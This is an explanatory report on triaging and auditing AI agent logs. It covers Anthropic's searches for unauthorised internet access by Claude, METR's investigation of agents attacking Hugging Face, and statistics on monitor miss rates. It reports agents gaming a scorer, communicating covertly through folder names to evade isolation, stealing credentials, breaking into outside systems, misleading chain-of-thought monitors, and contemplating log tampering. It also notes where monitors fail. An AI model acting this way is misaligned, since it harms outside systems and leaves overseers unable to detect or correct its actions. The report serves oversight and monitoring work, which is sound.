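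### Triage, step by step

Triage means sorting logs so that people read only those most likely to matter. For example, an office might have 1,000 logs from an agent like the one in the invoice run.

The first step is a simple filter, a program that searches every log for features such as a deleted file, a new mailbox rule or an email to an unknown address. The search takes little computing power, so it can cover them all, but it finds only the features someone listed. It would keep a run with a forwarding rule but drop one whose only fault was a miscopied figure. The keyword search in the audit by Rahman and colleagues similarly missed most of the unsafe actions.

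Next, a language model reads the logs that the filter kept, along with the original instructions, which it needs to judge whether an action was authorised. Different monitors miss different things. Anthropic tested several on the three incidents it first reported in July. The classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5 for cyberattacks would have blocked all three, and the ones that block dangerous actions in products like Claude Code would have blocked two. Monitors that read the chain of thought caught every incident except the one involving Mythos 5. Using more than one kind of monitor is sensible, although each adds false alarms.

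The third step is to group similar cases. If the monitor flags 30 runs for emailing the same unfamiliar address, and the address belongs to the firm's new accountant, one check can clear all 30 flags. However, one of those runs might also contain a forwarding rule, so a reviewer should clear only the flags for that address, not the entire runs.

Finally, people read the flagged runs. Each flag should link to the log entries that caused it, and the reviewer should be able to see the instruction and the steps before and after those entries. Reviewers may also miss fewer faults than they would in the unsorted logs, because people miss fewer targets when targets are more common, and about 15% of the flagged runs are faulty, compared with 1% of all runs.

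A fault that one step drops can't be recovered by the next, so the losses multiply:

share of faults found = share the filter keeps × share of those the model flags × share of those that people recognise

If the three steps of triage catch 95%, 90% and 80% of the faults that reach them, triage finds only 68% of all faults, even though each step seems adequate on its own. Making the filter stricter saves the most money, but later reviewers won't see the logs it removes.

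### Insights Generator

Some faults become clear only when a reviewer compares many logs. Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, describe a system built for this at the company Scale AI. The user asks a question, such as why an agent keeps failing, and several AI agents work on it:

1. "Scouts" each explore a sample of the logs and suggest hypotheses.
2. A coordinating agent decides which hypotheses are worth testing.
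3. "Investigators" each test one hypothesis against every log. A language model extracts the relevant feature from each log, and ordinary code counts how often it occurs in, say, failed and successful runs.
4. The coordinator writes a report containing only the confirmed findings. Each one states how common the pattern is and cites the logs that show it.

In one sample finding, agents used Python to answer difficult academic questions. In 94 of the 112 runs that used Python and got the answer wrong, the code ran without an error but implemented the wrong mathematical model. Someone who read three of those logs might suspect the pattern, but would have to read all of them to know how common it was.

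Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can do a similar job by having helper agents read logs and return short summaries. Manglik and colleagues split its work between scouts and investigators, as in Insights Generator, but did not give it the shared table of extracted features that Insights Generator uses. An analysis cost about $38 with Claude Code and $44 with Insights Generator, which took 48 minutes on average. On a set with longer logs, Insights Generator cost about $174 per analysis.

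The main test measured whether the reports help people fix an agent. Professional software engineers received a report from one tool, without knowing which, and had 90 minutes or two hours to improve the software around the agent. The researchers then ran the agent on tasks that neither the tools nor the engineers had used.

| Tasks | Original agent | After a Claude Code report | After an Insights Generator report |
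|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets (6 engineers per report) | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Long professional tasks (8 engineers per report) | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

The difference between the two reports was statistically significant for the spreadsheets (p = 0.016) and narrowly missed significance for the professional tasks (p = 0.053). But every engineer in a group got the same report, so the results compare one report from each tool, and one unusually good report could have produced the difference.

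It is also unclear how much either report helped, because every group of engineers had one. In a related test, a coding agent made the improvements instead of people. The original spreadsheet agent passed 41% to 44% of the tasks. It passed 78% after the coding agent improved it without logs or reports, and 84% after the coding agent improved it using reports from Insights Generator, so most of the gain in this test did not require log analysis.

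When 12 experts rated individual findings out of 5, Insights Generator and Claude Code scored almost the same, at 4.25 and 4.22, though the experts disagreed a great deal with each other. The gap was wider when AI judges compared whole reports in a tournament between several tools, where Insights Generator had a win rate of 76% and Claude Code 61%. The tournament result is weaker evidence than the engineers' results, because a report can look thorough without being useful.

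The researchers also removed parts of Insights Generator one at a time and had the coding agent use the resulting reports on the professional tasks. Only one removal changed the results by more than the usual variation between trials. Without the language model that extracts features from each log, the improved agent solved 19 of 144 tasks instead of 34. This was a single trial, but it suggests that counting events is a poor substitute for having a language model read each log.

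These tests measured whether the reports helped to fix common failures, not what share of hidden faults the tools found. The tools' design is also better suited to fixing common failures than to finding a single forwarding rule. A scout that read 20 of 1,000 logs at random would have an 18% chance of seeing at least one faulty run if there were ten, and a 2% chance if there were only one. If no scout came across the rule, nobody would suggest testing for it unless the user's question had mentioned it.

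Other tools leave more of the reading to people. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, summarises, groups and searches logs for human review, but Manglik and colleagues did not test it.

### Anthropic's searches

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity logs for tests in which Claude had reached the internet when it should not have. By the next day it had found the three incidents described in the previous section. Nobody could have read 141,006 logs in that time, so the search was a success for automated review. But it was late, since the earliest incident dated from April and the logs had been available all along.

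Anthropic used AI agents to search the logs because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of logs in which Claude had also had internet access. Staff came across them in August, while collecting logs to give to METR, and found a fourth incident. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. The attack had gone undiscovered for at least six months.

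The problem appears to have been that the monitor never received those logs, so a better monitor would not have helped. Before sorting anything, a team should list every system that could have produced relevant logs and check that it has the logs from each one.

Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million logs from its security researchers' work, training environments, helper agents and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and kept 9.2 million logs, about 2%. Reading those at four minutes each would have taken people almost 400 working years, so Claude reviewed them in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

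The result is good evidence that those logs do not contain thousands of similar break-ins by Claude, because a scan that found all four known cases would probably have found some of the others. It is weaker evidence that there were no more at all. Even if the four cases were a fair test of the scan, finding all four is consistent with a scan that catches only 40% of such incidents, the lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval. They were not an entirely fair test, because Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan, and all four came from tests built by the same outside company.

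The scan could also have missed a different kind of incident, such as an agent deleting important files on an internal server. The log might contain no public web address, so the first stage would drop it. In the second stage, Claude could have accepted a misleading explanation, as Anthropic's chain-of-thought monitors did with Mythos 5. Like any scan, it also couldn't find actions that the logs didn't record.

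"Nothing as severe" also leaves room for lesser problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four more kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
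- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool that fetches web pages

Some of these cases involved US government websites. Anthropic considers them much less severe than the earlier incidents and says those found so far had minimal real-world impact. They are consistent with the result of the wide scan, but they show that the result did not mean there were no other unauthorised actions.

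### Activity spread across many runs

A reviewer who reads logs one at a time can miss the connections between them. The attack on Hugging Face is one example. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a piece of software using a particular flaw. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 took part in the attack.

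The agents communicated through Artifactory, the service from which they installed software packages. They created folders there and put messages in the folder names, which other agents could read. Most of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for a way to cheat the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

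Different agents carried out different parts of the attack. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the message board. The next morning, the same agent found that uploading a malicious dataset made Hugging Face's server return unrelated data. A second agent repeated the upload and shared its method, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to try it. That afternoon, a third agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers.

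The agents often wrote openly about the message board and the attack, so a reviewer could have seen from any one of these logs that something was wrong. Finding out how many agents were involved, or who had started the work, required more than one log. METR sampled 30 runs at random and found that 9 of the agents had received tasks that traced back to a single coordinating agent, sometimes through several others.

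Some actions also looked different once the investigators knew about the group. Several agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks so that the others could learn from the result. Read alone, the log of such an agent might seem to show only a crashed run. Other agents left small programs to send information about the scorer to the message board after their runs ended, so these messages didn't appear in their own logs.

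A simple check across runs might have detected the messages earlier. Agents that are supposed to be isolated have little reason to mention the same strange folder name, so a program could look for unusual text that appears in many of their logs. Shared instructions and software would cause false alarms, and agents could evade the check by rewording their messages. But here almost every message began with the letters "zz", which the agents used to keep them at the top of the list.

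### How METR read the logs

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 logs to review, many of them several million tokens long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, which would take about 52 hours to read at 240 words a minute. Reading just the first million tokens of each log would have taken one person more than 40 working years.

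The first problem was choosing which logs to review. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in, such as Hugging Face's web address. After the investigators pointed out that this left gaps, OpenAI searched for the message board's address instead and found 1,196 logs, some of which were already in the first set. Because OpenAI had first searched for signs of the attack, the first set was bound to favour agents that took part in it over those that had only used the board.

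The investigators also had a separate record of the messages. They matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them follow a piece of work from one log to the next. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and many of them directed other agents. This cost about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per log. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators checked selected excerpts by hand.

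METR acknowledges that this method was unreliable. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of logs. The results also depended on how the investigators worded their questions. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their logs, while some looser searches found around 50%.

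The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and had described the change as harmless. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. The investigators didn't notice any lies, but they were not confident that they would have.

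METR thinks a person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but nobody had that much time. Anyone with this many logs has to make the same compromise. It seems reasonable to have AI agents find evidence and people check the important findings against the original log, as long as everyone remembers that the agents may also have left something out.

The investigators estimated how much their collection had left out by taking 100 messages at random and trying to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. The logs contained only a little over 90% of it because many had pieces missing. The investigators could do this check because the messages and the logs were separate records of the same events.

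### Sampling the logs that nobody flagged

Reading the logs a monitor flags shows how often it raises a false alarm, but not how often it misses a fault. One way to estimate the misses is to read a random sample of the logs it did not flag.

In the earlier example, the monitor flags 58 of 1,000 runs and leaves 942 unflagged, one of which is faulty. If a reviewer reads 100 of the 942 at random, there is an 89% chance that the faulty run will not be among them. Finding no faults therefore says little about a monitor this good. To work out how little, let *p* be the share of unflagged runs that are faulty. The chance of reading *n* runs and finding only sound ones is about

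(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance of finding no faults in *n* randomly chosen unflagged runs falls to 5% when the fault rate *p* is roughly 3/*n*. So a reviewer who checks 100 of these runs and finds no faults can be 95% confident that no more than about 3% of the unflagged runs are faulty. But 3% of the 942 unflagged runs is 28. If the monitor caught 9 faults and missed 28, it would be catching only 24% of them, not 90%.

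The office can get a much better estimate by gradually building up a larger sample. Suppose the agent does 1,000 runs a week, and somebody reads 100 unflagged ones each week for 30 weeks, which takes less than seven hours a week at four minutes per run. By the end, the monitor has caught 270 faults, and the reviewer has read 3,000 of about 28,200 unflagged runs. If 3 of those 3,000 are faulty, the best estimate is that the monitor missed 28 faults and caught 91%. The 95% interval for its catch rate is about 77% to 98%.

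This assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault in the sample. In the programming experiment, people resolved only 39% of silent defects. If the reviewer recognised faults at that rate, the 3 found would suggest about 72 misses instead of 28, and the monitor's estimated catch rate would fall to 79%. Reviewers may also read carelessly if they know that the monitor has already passed these runs. Mixing these runs with flagged ones, unlabelled, could help.

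Sampling takes much more time when logs are long. Reading 100 runs as long as the Mythos 5 run would take about a year. A reviewer could instead sample short stretches of many logs, much as METR sampled single messages, but a stretch that contains the calculator entry might not contain the invoice that contradicts it.

Random sampling is also nearly useless for finding very rare incidents. The four incidents at Anthropic involved seven runs. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of seven such runs among 481 million, reviewers would have to read about 35% of the logs, or 167 million. A second search with a different filter, such as one for unexpected changes to files instead of web addresses, is more practical. If it turned up mostly new incidents, the first search probably missed many others too.
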